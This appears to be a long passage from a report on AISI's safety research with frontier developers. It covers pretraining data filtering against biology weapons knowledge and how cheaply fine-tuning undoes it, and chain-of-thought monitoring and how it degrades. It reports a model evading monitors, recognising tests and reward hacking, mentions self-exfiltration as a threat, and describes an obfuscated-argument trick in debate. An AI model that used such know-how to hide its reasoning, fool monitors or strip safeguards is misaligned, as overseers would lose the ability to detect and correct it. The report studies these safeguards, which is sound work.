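Training one model took about 3.14 × 10²² operations. Building the full two-stage filter and running it on all the data would add 0.83% to that, and the weak filter added 0.61%. More than half of the 0.83% came from using a language model to write training examples for the classifier, which a developer would only need to do once.

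The "under 1%" figure counts only arithmetic, and filtering looks more demanding when measured in machine time. The filtering run occupied 80 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models, for about a day and a half. That is roughly 2,900 GPU-hours, compared with about 15,600 to train one model. The GPUs may have been idle for part of that time, since keyword matching runs on ordinary processors, and a developer can reuse a filtered dataset for many models.

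### What the filtered models knew

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as Pythia, which some of the poisoning experiments used. The team trained one model on unfiltered data until it scored at least 50% on WMDP-Bio, then trained the filtered versions on the same number of tokens. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, or about 80 per parameter, four times the ratio in most of the poisoning runs. By the usual rule of thumb, training one took about as much compute as training a 13-billion-parameter model in the poisoning study. AISI could therefore pretrain models of this size without a frontier developer, although it needed donated and public computers for other parts of the work.

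WMDP-Bio was a poor test in its original form. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models answered more than half of the questions correctly when they saw only the options. The team set aside the 405 questions that all three answered correctly this way and treated the remaining 868 as the more reliable test.

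| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

On the more reliable questions, filtering removed about half of the models' margin above guessing. The rest may come from real knowledge gained from permitted biology text, or from shortcuts left in the questions. A second version of the test suggests that shortcuts explain much of it. In that version, the researchers give the model the question and measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so it can't compare the options. The filtered models scored close to chance on this version.

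The team found that filtering did not lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. They caution that removing so much text could have effects that standard benchmarks don't detect. The models were also weak for their size by the standards of 2025, and filtering might have harmed a stronger model more.

### Teaching the knowledge back

For comparison, the researchers added two common kinds of safeguard to the unfiltered model after pretraining. The first, "circuit breaking", trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes text on the forbidden subject, but not on other subjects. The second combined circuit breaking with training against artificial disturbances of that internal activity, to make the safeguard harder to bypass. Before any tampering, both were about as good as filtering, slightly better on multiple-choice questions and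 slightly worse on questions where the model could not compare the options.

The difference appeared when the team fine-tuned all the models on the 24,453 papers, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted this attack throughout, more than ten times as long as the safeguards added after training. Even harmless fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, while the filtered models showed no more knowledge of the forbidden subject than before. This matters because many people adapt open models to their own work with no intention of breaking the safeguards.

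The one exception was an attack that directly manipulated the filtered models' internal activity during multiple-choice questions and raised their scores considerably. It failed when the models could not compare the answer options, so the researchers suspect that it improved the models' test-taking rather than recovering any biology knowledge.

Besides filtering the training data, the researchers tried adding false biology to it. Anthropic had reported success with a similar technique, which trains a model on invented documents to change what it treats as true. In this study the approach failed, and training on the false documents often raised the models' scores on the filtered subject, perhaps because even wrong biology made the models better at recognising plausible answers.

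O'Brien and colleagues call 10,000 training steps "not a very large amount", since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect finding good text to train on to be harder, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates the obstacle, because it includes writing the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the papers in the datasets came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research.

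### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model lacks certain facts but can still use them when they are in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A model with a web search tool could get the same help, so filtering does little against someone who can find the right document. The team points out that such a person also needs the model less.

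Circuit breaking helps here because it disrupts how the model handles the subject, wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstract, every defence failed.

This weakness could be useful in a closed model. A company could train one filtered model and connect it to a restricted library only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. The company would not have this control over an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can connect it to any library.

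Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so removing them leaves a gap in what the model knows, whereas a model needs no particular facts to be rude or willing to help a criminal. This explanation fits the evidence they cite.

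### The protein-model study

In October 2026, a second study measured how long the effects of filtering last. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The models learn to fill in hidden letters, and in doing so pick up patterns that help scientists predict how a protein behaves. These models are usually open-weight, and their developers have often relied on filtering viral proteins out of the training data as a safeguard.

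The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. For each size, they compared a model trained on unfiltered data with versions trained on data that excluded either all viral proteins or only those from narrower groups of viruses.

In models from 35 million to 3 billion parameters, the filter worsened predictions of viral sequences but not of other proteins, for which the loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any size. The effect was larger in larger models. One test compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect a protein with laboratory measurements, using a correlation in which 1 means the rankings match perfectly. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter but only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by almost exactly the same amount with or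 without the filter.

At the largest size, a single family of viruses accounted for about three quarters of the average measured decline in sequence prediction. The unfiltered models were best at predicting that family, so they had more ability there for filtering to remove.

The filter's effect was also cheap to reverse. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had removed, until the models matched the unfiltered ones. For the largest model, this took between 14 and 24 × 10¹⁸ operations, which cost $47 to $79 in rented computer time. They conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard and may need to be combined with controls on access to the models or the data. They trained only one model in each configuration, and their tests measure how well the models predict viral proteins, not their ability to cause harm.

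AISI staff helped write this much less favourable assessment of a safeguard that their colleagues had promoted fourteen months earlier. Seven of the twelve authors, including two of the four joint first authors, were from AISI, and one of the two corresponding authors listed a DSIT address. The others were from Oxford, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Broad Institute, or worked independently. None was from a frontier developer, and none had worked on *Deep Ignorance*.

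### Why the results differ

The two studies' measurements are surprisingly close, although the studies seem to disagree about whether the effects of filtering last. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens, which takes about 13 × 10¹⁸ operations by the usual rule of thumb. That is just under the range for the largest protein model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such an attack on the language model would cost about $50.

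The two papers disagree mostly about the standard of comparison, so both conclusions can be true. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering lasted more than ten times as long as other safeguards for open-weight models. Maiwald and colleagues compared the cost of undoing the filtering with what an attacker could afford, and almost anyone could afford the cost of under $80. O'Brien and colleagues present the 10,000 training steps as an attack that their models withstood, while Maiwald and colleagues present them as the amount of training it takes to recover the lost performance.

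Data availability is a more substantial difference. Most of the relevant protein sequences are in public databases in a standard format, so the attacker can start training on them almost at once. Someone attacking a language model has to find and select suitable text, and nobody has measured how much of that work a successful attack requires.

Results from other studies vary far more, largely because researchers measure recovery in different ways. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data of models with up to about a billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until their loss on such papers matched that of an unfiltered model.

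| Study | Largest model | What the filter removed | Test of recovery | Fine-tuning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion parameters | Medicine | Loss on medical papers | 0.1 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Loss on encyclopedia articles | 85–92 million |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology related to weapons risk | Accuracy on exam questions | Resisted up to 305 million |
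| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Loss on viral sequences | Up to 1.4 billion |

The lowest figure, 0.1 million tokens, is about the length of a novel, and the model probably didn't learn medicine from so little text. The unfiltered model in that study had learned medicine from web pages, so it was not used to the style of research papers. A filtered model can reach the same loss quickly by learning the vocabulary and layout of such papers, without learning many facts. In the encyclopedia study, the unfiltered model had trained on the same kind of text that the test used, so the filtered model had more to learn to match it. Exam questions require specific facts, which presumably take even longer to learn. Glarou and Jaggi also chose whichever training settings restored the loss fastest, which favours the attacker.

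It is also unclear whether filtering lasts longer in larger models. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein study, the largest model needed more fine-tuning to undo the filtering than the smaller ones did, both in total and as a share of its pretraining. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that this share fell as their language models grew. They gave larger models more pretraining text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount, which may explain the difference. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger than any of these, so neither trend reliably predicts how they would behave.

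Glarou and Jaggi mainly aimed to make the effects of filtering last longer. At regular intervals during pretraining, they ran one training step in reverse on some of the removed medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. In their largest model, this raised the amount of fine-tuning needed to undo the filtering about twentyfold, from 0.10 million to 2.09 million tokens, with little damage to general ability. By the same measure, an unlearning method applied after pretraining took only 0.15 million tokens to undo.

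### What frontier developers have published

Frontier developers also filter their pretraining data, but they publish little about how. OpenAI said it had reused the filters from GPT-4o, an earlier closed model, to remove harmful text, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", from the data for gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a companion paper from OpenAI, adds that the company roughly halved the data it used from several biology datasets. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed statements like these from several developers and found that none explained precisely what the company had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result.

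Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director and a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, said of the companies, "They are incredibly secretive, and don't really tell you anything" (Goldman, 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*). She attributed the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

Among frontier developers, Anthropic has published the most on pretraining data filtering. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), published a week or two after *Deep Ignorance*, describes an experiment on the company's own pretraining data. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed what it flagged and pretrained new models. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tests. Guessing scores 25%,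 so the filter removed a third of the margin above chance. By the same calculation, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% to 46% of the margin on the full set of questions, though the models differed and the selection of questions probably did too. O'Brien described the results as similar.

The Anthropic study describes its models only as medium-sized and leaves resistance to fine-tuning for future work. *Deep Ignorance* fills both gaps. The Anthropic researchers also tried having a much larger model double-check the flagged documents, a design similar to the two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance*, but the filter stopped working and the harmful score rose slightly. The larger model had been the best judge on artificial test documents, so a filter's score on such a test may be a poor predictor of its performance on real web text.

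Rathi, who is at Anthropic and Stanford, and Radford, an independent researcher, later tested a more precise form of filtering. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a history article could keep everything except its two sentences about surgery. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, their model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. Under fine-tuning, token removal lasted 13 times as long as unlearning, while document filtering lasted only 1.5 times as long. Rathi and Radford write that they lacked the resources to train models large enough to test real dangerous capabilities, so despite Rathi's Anthropic affiliation, they worked at a smaller scale than *Deep Ignorance*.

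Shilov and colleagues, most of whom were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tried to reduce the harm from documents that a filter misses. They reserved a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, let flagged documents change only that part, and deleted it after training. Missed documents tended to change the same part, so they did less harm than they would after ordinary filtering. The method needed about 6% more compute to reach the same general ability. The researchers cite the poisoning study as one reason to worry about missed documents.

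*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea into a set of removable modules, one for each sensitive subject, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. A company could switch on the virology module for a hospital and leave it off for everyone else. This takes one training run instead of the five needed for separately filtered models. The removed knowledge was about as hard to restore as with filtering, at least for an attacker with half a million tokens. Most of the team worked at AE Studio, a software company, and two were at Anthropic.

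None of these four papers lists an author from AISI. AISI and Anthropic have worked separately on filtering and cited each other's results, even though they ran the poisoning study together at about the same time. AISI's published evidence about filtering comes from models that it and its non-commercial partners trained, and it has published no tests of the filters that frontier developers use on their commercial models.

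## Joint papers of argument and theory: chain-of-thought monitoring and debate

In the summer of 2025, AISI researchers and frontier developers also published two joint papers without new experiments. One argues that developers should protect chain-of-thought monitoring, a way of supervising AI models that they could easily lose. The other proves a theorem about debate, another supervision method, which is still at the research stage.

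### Why a model might have to reason in text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) deals with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer or act. A second program, usually another language model, can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. The joint first authors were Tomek Korbak of AISI and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Of the 41 authors, six worked at AISI and 24 at frontier developers: eleven at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and one each at Meta and Amazon. In a footnote, the authors say they speak for themselves and not necessarily for their institutions.

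Its central argument starts from the design of the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all frontier models. A Transformer processes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Results move up the stack, and later tokens can draw on what the model computed for earlier ones. But a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through the token the model writes and then reads as new input. As a rough illustration, a model with 100 layers can perform at most 100 layers' worth of consecutive steps before it has to write something down. If it writes 1,000 tokens, the limit rises to about 100,000.

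A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying its own parameters out of a company's computers, need this kind of planning.

This part of the argument shows that the text contains information the model uses, but not that a person can read it, since a model could in principle give words completely different meanings. The argument for readability rests on the observation that pretraining on human writing leaves current models with a strong tendency to use language as people do. Further training could change that tendency, unlike the limit on layers, which is part of the architecture.

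On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning even though it doesn't need to, which the paper calls a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity. A monitor can still catch misbehaviour in this reasoning, but an innocent-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that the model is safe, because the model may not have written down the reasoning that mattered. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity.

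Chain-of-thought monitoring had already had considerable success. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers, without grading the reasoning, so a model gains nothing directly by making its reasoning look good. When models exploited flaws in a scoring system, they often wrote that they were doing so, with phrases like "Let's hack". Reading the chain of thought had also helped researchers discover broken tests and cases where a model had recognised that it was being tested.

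### How developers could lose it

Korbak and colleagues describe four developments that could make chains of thought less useful to a monitor. The simplest is a large increase in the kind of training developers already do, with rewards only for the final answer. Nothing in such training keeps the text close to ordinary English, and earlier experiments had shown models drifting away from it.

Developers might also train the chain of thought directly, for instance to make it shorter or to remove offensive content. The model may then learn to write acceptable reasoning that no longer reflects how it reaches its answers. Training the answers to please people may also change the reasoning indirectly, because the same parameters produce both.

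The last development is a change of architecture. Researchers have built models that carry out many reasoning steps in internal numbers, without putting those steps into words. Such a model could do long reasoning that a monitor can't read.

Companies have commercial reasons to do several of these things. Shorter chains of thought cost less to produce, and reasoning in numbers could be more efficient than reasoning in words. A company that holds back for the sake of monitoring may fall behind one that doesn't, so researchers from rival companies have a good reason to make the case together.

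### Three requests

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" recommends that frontier developers build standard evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents released with new models), and weigh the results when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

These requests leave companies considerable discretion. The request to publish applies once credible evaluations exist, and a developer may stop if the evaluations turn out to have no safety value for its purposes. As examples of the third request, the authors suggest that a developer might return to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training, or document its decision to deploy a new architecture that is hard to monitor. A developer might also accept a small loss of monitorability if training the chain of thought made the model much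 better behaved. The authors set no level of monitorability below which a company should hold back a model.

They also make no recommendation on whether companies should show users the chain of thought. Users could report problems, but a company that expects the public to read its model's reasoning has a motive to train that reasoning to look safe.

There were good technical reasons for this caution. Nobody had a standard measure of monitorability in July 2025, so there was little to base a threshold on. The authors also thought it plausible, though far from clear, that some training of the chain of thought could make models substantially safer, in which case an absolute rule against it would do harm. The published text doesn't show whether the 24 company authors would have accepted a firmer demand.

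### Measurements and norms

The paper suggests measuring how readable a model's reasoning is, how much the model can do without writing any, whether changing the text changes the answer, and how often a monitor catches misbehaviour in practice. Within five months, two of the companies had published similar tests.

Google DeepMind's paper, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, October 2025), used a language model to give each chain of thought two scores from 0 to 4, one for legibility and one for coverage. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains every step that person would need to reach the answer. The researchers scored only chains of thought that led to correct answers on hard problems, where the model had presumably needed to reason in text.

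Five models scored close to the maximum. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.8% for legibility and 99.4% for coverage, and the lowest scores, from the open-weight model Qwen3 235B, were 97.3% and 95.3%. These scores come from exam-style questions, and Emmons and colleagues warn that they may overstate how monitorable the models are elsewhere. The method also doesn't test whether a chain of thought, however clear and complete, is the reasoning that produced the answer.

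OpenAI followed in December with a larger set of tests, in which a monitor has to work out something about what a model did. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, score the outcome as

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR is the share of cases with the property in question, such as cheating on a task, that the monitor identifies. TNR is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the runs with cheating and clears 80% of the runs without cheating scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that never flags anything scores zero, although it would be right 99% of the time if only one run in a hundred involved cheating.

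OpenAI described most frontier reasoning models as "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so" in its summary of the work, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*. Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor, and reading the chain of thought worked far better than watching only actions and final answers. Guan and colleagues wrote that a decline in monitorability over time would be "a critical warning signal" to rely on it less.

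The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, then turned the paper's argument into recommended norms in its *Issue Brief*, published on 27 January 2026. The brief cites Korbak and colleagues and repeats their requests for evaluations, publication and use in decisions. It also makes recommendations on two points that the joint paper had described only as risks. All else equal, it recommends that developers avoid training chains of thought to "look nice" and prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long problems until other ways of inspecting a model work as well. But the brief says other considerations may override several of these recommendations, so a company could depart from all of them and still claim to have followed it.

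Some of the joint paper's authors did much of the follow-up work. Scott Emmons and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind worked on the legibility measure, and Bowen Baker and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI worked on the g-mean² tests. AISI and Google DeepMind also based part of their December 2025 research partnership on the paper. Korbak seems to have moved from AISI to OpenAI, since he calls Baker "my OpenAI colleague" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk about the same argument.

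This overlap makes the paper's influence hard to isolate. The joint paper relies heavily on a March 2025 study by Baker, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers, which had already warned that training against a monitor can make a model's reasoning less honest. OpenAI might well have built its tests without the joint paper. The joint paper more plausibly helped spread a shared position across companies, as the Frontier Model Forum's use of it suggests.

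### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, less than nine months after publishing its tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". It cites the joint paper to explain why chains of thought should give a monitor more information than actions alone.

Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence that a monitor needed. When OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at equal lengths, the gap narrowed as the chains got longer, but Astra remained harder to monitor in two of the test environments even then. Astra's actions and final answers were more revealing than its predecessor's, but monitors that could see everything still generally did worse. Astra evaded its monitors in some of the tests where OpenAI instructed it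 to.

AISI's own pre-release tests bear directly on the argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. In one test, Astra had to solve competition mathematics problems without any chain of thought. AISI reported the result as a time horizon, which is how long humans need for problems that the model solves half the time. The time horizon rose from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra. AISI cautioned that Astra's figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

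An increase of this size weakens the case for monitoring even if the argument from architecture is correct. Long reasoning may still have to pass through text, but the threshold is now higher, so more tasks fall below it. Korbak and colleagues had listed this among the limitations of their argument. OpenAI does report one reassuring result, which is that when it gave Astra mathematical side tasks hard enough to need written reasoning, a monitor with access to everything always noticed them.

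AISI also found that Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for its predecessor. A monitor has less reason to trust a chain of thought when the model has more control over it. Astra's reasoning was still generally understandable, though it was more compressed and contained more unclear phrases. AISI had little time, could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

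AISI found that in long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the chain-of-thought summaries that OpenAI's interface provides to users were missing. This affects AISI's own work, because it had intended to monitor such summaries during its cyber evaluations.

OpenAI does not know why Astra's control over its reasoning increased. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the chain of thought directly, and quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain the increase. That does not rule out the possibility that a new architecture helps Astra solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning. The press reported that Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly to allow more reasoning between written tokens, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. If the reports are right, the company adopted a mild form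 of the architectural change that the joint paper had warned about.

OpenAI gives two main reasons for releasing the model anyway. Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect security and safety restrictions, and the worst monitoring results came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to misbehave. It also extended automated monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. But the better behaviour in tests is somewhat less reassuring because, in simulations of ordinary coding work, Astra's reasoning showed signs that the model recognised a test in 9.6% of cases, up from 2.8%.

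OpenAI calls preserving monitorability "a core goal" of its research programme in its *Safety Overview* of the launch. In the system card, OpenAI adds that it will not accept further degradation "beyond a limit", which it doesn't specify, without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

### Disclosure without a limit

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. They proposed five indicators and found that no developer fully reports all five. (Jacob Davies is not the Davies who worked on the two studies of pretraining data.)

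| Indicator | What it would show | Disclosure by all three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Access for qualified outsiders to raw chains of thought and details of the architecture | Whether the model still needs written reasoning | Partial |
| Naturalness | Whether people can read the reasoning | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text reflects what the model actually computed | Partial |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour the monitor misses | Partial |
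| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than without | Full |

Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting the full set is feasible, since each indicator has been reported by at least one company. That conclusion is a little generous, because companies have only partly reported four of the five. The companies also use different tests and definitions, so their models cannot be compared directly. This is a poor result for the joint paper's first request, that developers converge on standard measures.

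The same audit contains the best evidence that the paper helped establish a norm of disclosure. In March 2026, OpenAI became the first developer to report uplift in an ordinary model release, with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and all three companies now report it. They have also published bad news. Anthropic has raised concerns about the monitorability of its most powerful models, and Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, though still legible.

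Disclosing the results also exposed OpenAI to criticism. The Stack headlined its report *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, and Gizmodo pointed to the gap between OpenAI's stated principle and its product in *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. US senator Chris Van Hollen pressed OpenAI's chief executive about the model. A company that wanted only good publicity would have had reason to omit the results.

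One can argue just as easily that the paper constrained no one. Monitorability declined at OpenAI, and the other two companies reported difficulties of their own. Davies and Bearman observe that OpenAI released Astra while acknowledging the decline, which suggests that reputational pressure alone may not be enough.

Both readings are right, because the three requests were about procedure. OpenAI built evaluations, published unwelcome results and explained in the system card why it was releasing the model regardless, so it did almost everything requested in the joint paper. Only OpenAI can know how much the results influenced its decision, but even a developer that weighed them conscientiously could have released Astra without going against the paper. The paper probably helped outsiders, including AISI, to see the decline as it happened, but it set no agreed point at which a company should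 stop, and AISI has no power to impose one.

A later result suggests that developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to write shorter chains of thought, which lowered its scores for coverage and legibility. They then added a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for giving information about the output that the prompt doesn't already reveal. On one set of science questions, this recovered 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability.

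The method is in some tension with the advice to leave chains of thought alone, because it trains them directly. However, it does not use a monitor's verdicts as the reward, so the model is not trained to satisfy a particular monitor. Anwar and colleagues also applied the training to models whose reasoning they had not first degraded, and those models became more monitorable too. It is not yet known whether the method would help a model like Astra.

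### Debate and the obfuscated-arguments problem

If chains of thought become less informative, developers will depend more on other ways to supervise models whose work people can't easily judge. One candidate is debate, which Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to repair a serious weakness in the method.

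A revised version from July 2026 confirms that the paper is joint work between AISI and Google DeepMind, but it lists Irving at an organisation called Resolution, so he has apparently left his post as AISI's chief scientist. It also adds three authors from the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Texas at Austin.

In a debate, two AI systems argue over an answer, and a human judge who could not have produced or checked the whole answer decides which system is right. Suppose one system writes a large change to a computer program and the other claims that one function gives a wrong result. They narrow the dispute until it concerns a single fact, such as which version of a software library is installed, and the judge only has to check that fact. If every claim divides into ten smaller ones and the debate goes three levels deep, the full argument has 1,000 pieces, but the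 judge looks at only one. Developers would reward the winner to train both systems to argue well, in the hope that honest arguments win.

A dishonest debater can defeat this scheme by dividing an easy question into hard ones. To argue that 8,633 is prime, for example, the debater can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that no range contains an actual factor. The claim is false for the range that includes 89, because 89 × 97 = 8,633.

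Anyone can find that factor with a calculator. But when a number is the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long, a quick test shows that it isn't prime, while no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Both debaters know that one of the claims is false, but neither can tell which. The honest debater has to challenge a range at random, so it will probably pick one where the claim is true and lose. This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, which had also appeared in earlier debate experiments.

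Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had avoided the problem in a 2024 paper by making debaters write out the complete argument in a form people could check. This gives up the main attraction of debate, which is that nobody has to write or read the whole argument.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

The new protocol gives the two systems different jobs. The prover answers the question and divides its argument into subclaims. The estimator estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then chooses a subclaim to examine further and labels the estimator's probability for it as too high, too low or about right. They repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

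In each round, the prover's reward is

reward = rᵏ × a × (answer − p)

Here p is the estimator's probability for the claim under examination, and a is +1 if the prover called p too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. In the last round, "answer" is the person's judgement, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, the protocol draws random answers to the next set of subclaims according to the estimator's probabilities and works out what they imply for the claim. This checks whether the estimator is consistent between rounds. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

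Consider ten subclaims, one of them false, with no way for either side to tell which. In the original debate, the honest side finds the flaw one time in ten. If the dishonest side repeats the trick at each of three levels, the chance falls to one in a thousand. In the new protocol, the estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover has to choose one and commit to a direction. Suppose that it says 90% is too low and a person then judges the subclaim. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.1. One time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9. The average gain is

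0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover also gains nothing on average by saying that 90% is too high. It could gain only if it had more information than the estimator about where the flaw is. The proof therefore lets the estimator consult the prover's strategy as often as it needs to, so that it can reproduce any information the prover has. The estimator then constructs probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions.

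An honest prover also needs protection, because a dishonest estimator might give false probabilities and correct them gradually to avoid a large penalty. The factor r is less than 1 and k counts down to zero, so later rounds are worth more. By the time a person judges the estimator, the penalty outweighs anything it gained earlier.

### The theorem and its assumption

This protection works only if small errors in the subclaims can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. Suppose that each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, in any combination. The argument is ρ-stable if

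P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

For example, an argument might conclude that most of six studies found a drug effective, because four of them did. If one of those four is wrong, the studies split three to three, with no majority. If exactly one of the four is wrong and each is equally likely to be wrong, ε is 1/4 and the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ has to be 4. With the same two-thirds majority, ρ stays at 4 for any number of studies. An argument in which all q steps must hold has ρ = q, because any single error defeats it.

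The theorem has two parts. If the prover can answer every subclaim it raises and has a stable way to divide its argument, an honest prover can earn an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator, where d is the depth of the debate. And for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds the average reward to

P(the prover's answer is correct) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is an error that the estimator can reduce by doing more computation. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, an honest prover earns at least 1/64, or about 0.016. A prover that gives the right answer half the time earns at most about 0.008 plus η. As long as η is small enough, training that rewards the prover should therefore push it towards correct answers.

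Only the honest prover's guarantee depends on stability. The protocol may reject a true but unstable argument, but a dishonest prover gains nothing from the instability. Rejecting true arguments is safer than accepting false ones, though it excludes a lot of useful reasoning. A mathematical proof usually depends on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking proofs by computer and reserving debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

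The computation required is a bigger obstacle than the paper's summary implies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the estimator needs computation comparable to the prover's, but their bound contains the factor 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is about 260,000 for six subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the researchers treat q as a small constant. But the protocol improves most on random challenges when q is much larger than ρ, and the bound is then enormous. A trained language model might produce good enough probabilities with far less computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend experiments that could test this but report no results.

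The guarantee also holds only on average across questions, and it assumes that the people who judge the last step don't make systematic mistakes. The paper doesn't solve that problem, which Irving and others have written about separately.

The theorem in the original June 2025 version was wrong. It used a different definition of stability, based on how likely one subclaim is given the others, and the proof did not work with that definition. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, the three academics who joined the paper for its 2026 revision, found and corrected the error. They needed only the published text from AISI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's monitorability scores for Astra are harder to check because, as Davies and Bearman point out, the companies' disclosures rest mainly on private tests that outsiders struggle to repeat.

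## How the research questions are chosen

Outsiders could correct the debate theorem because the whole proof was public. Much less is public about why AISI and Google DeepMind researchers chose that problem, or how AISI and its partners choose any joint project. The choice of subject matters for AISI's independence because a company that wants to avoid embarrassment has less need to dispute a result if nobody investigates the awkward question.

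### Where the projects came from

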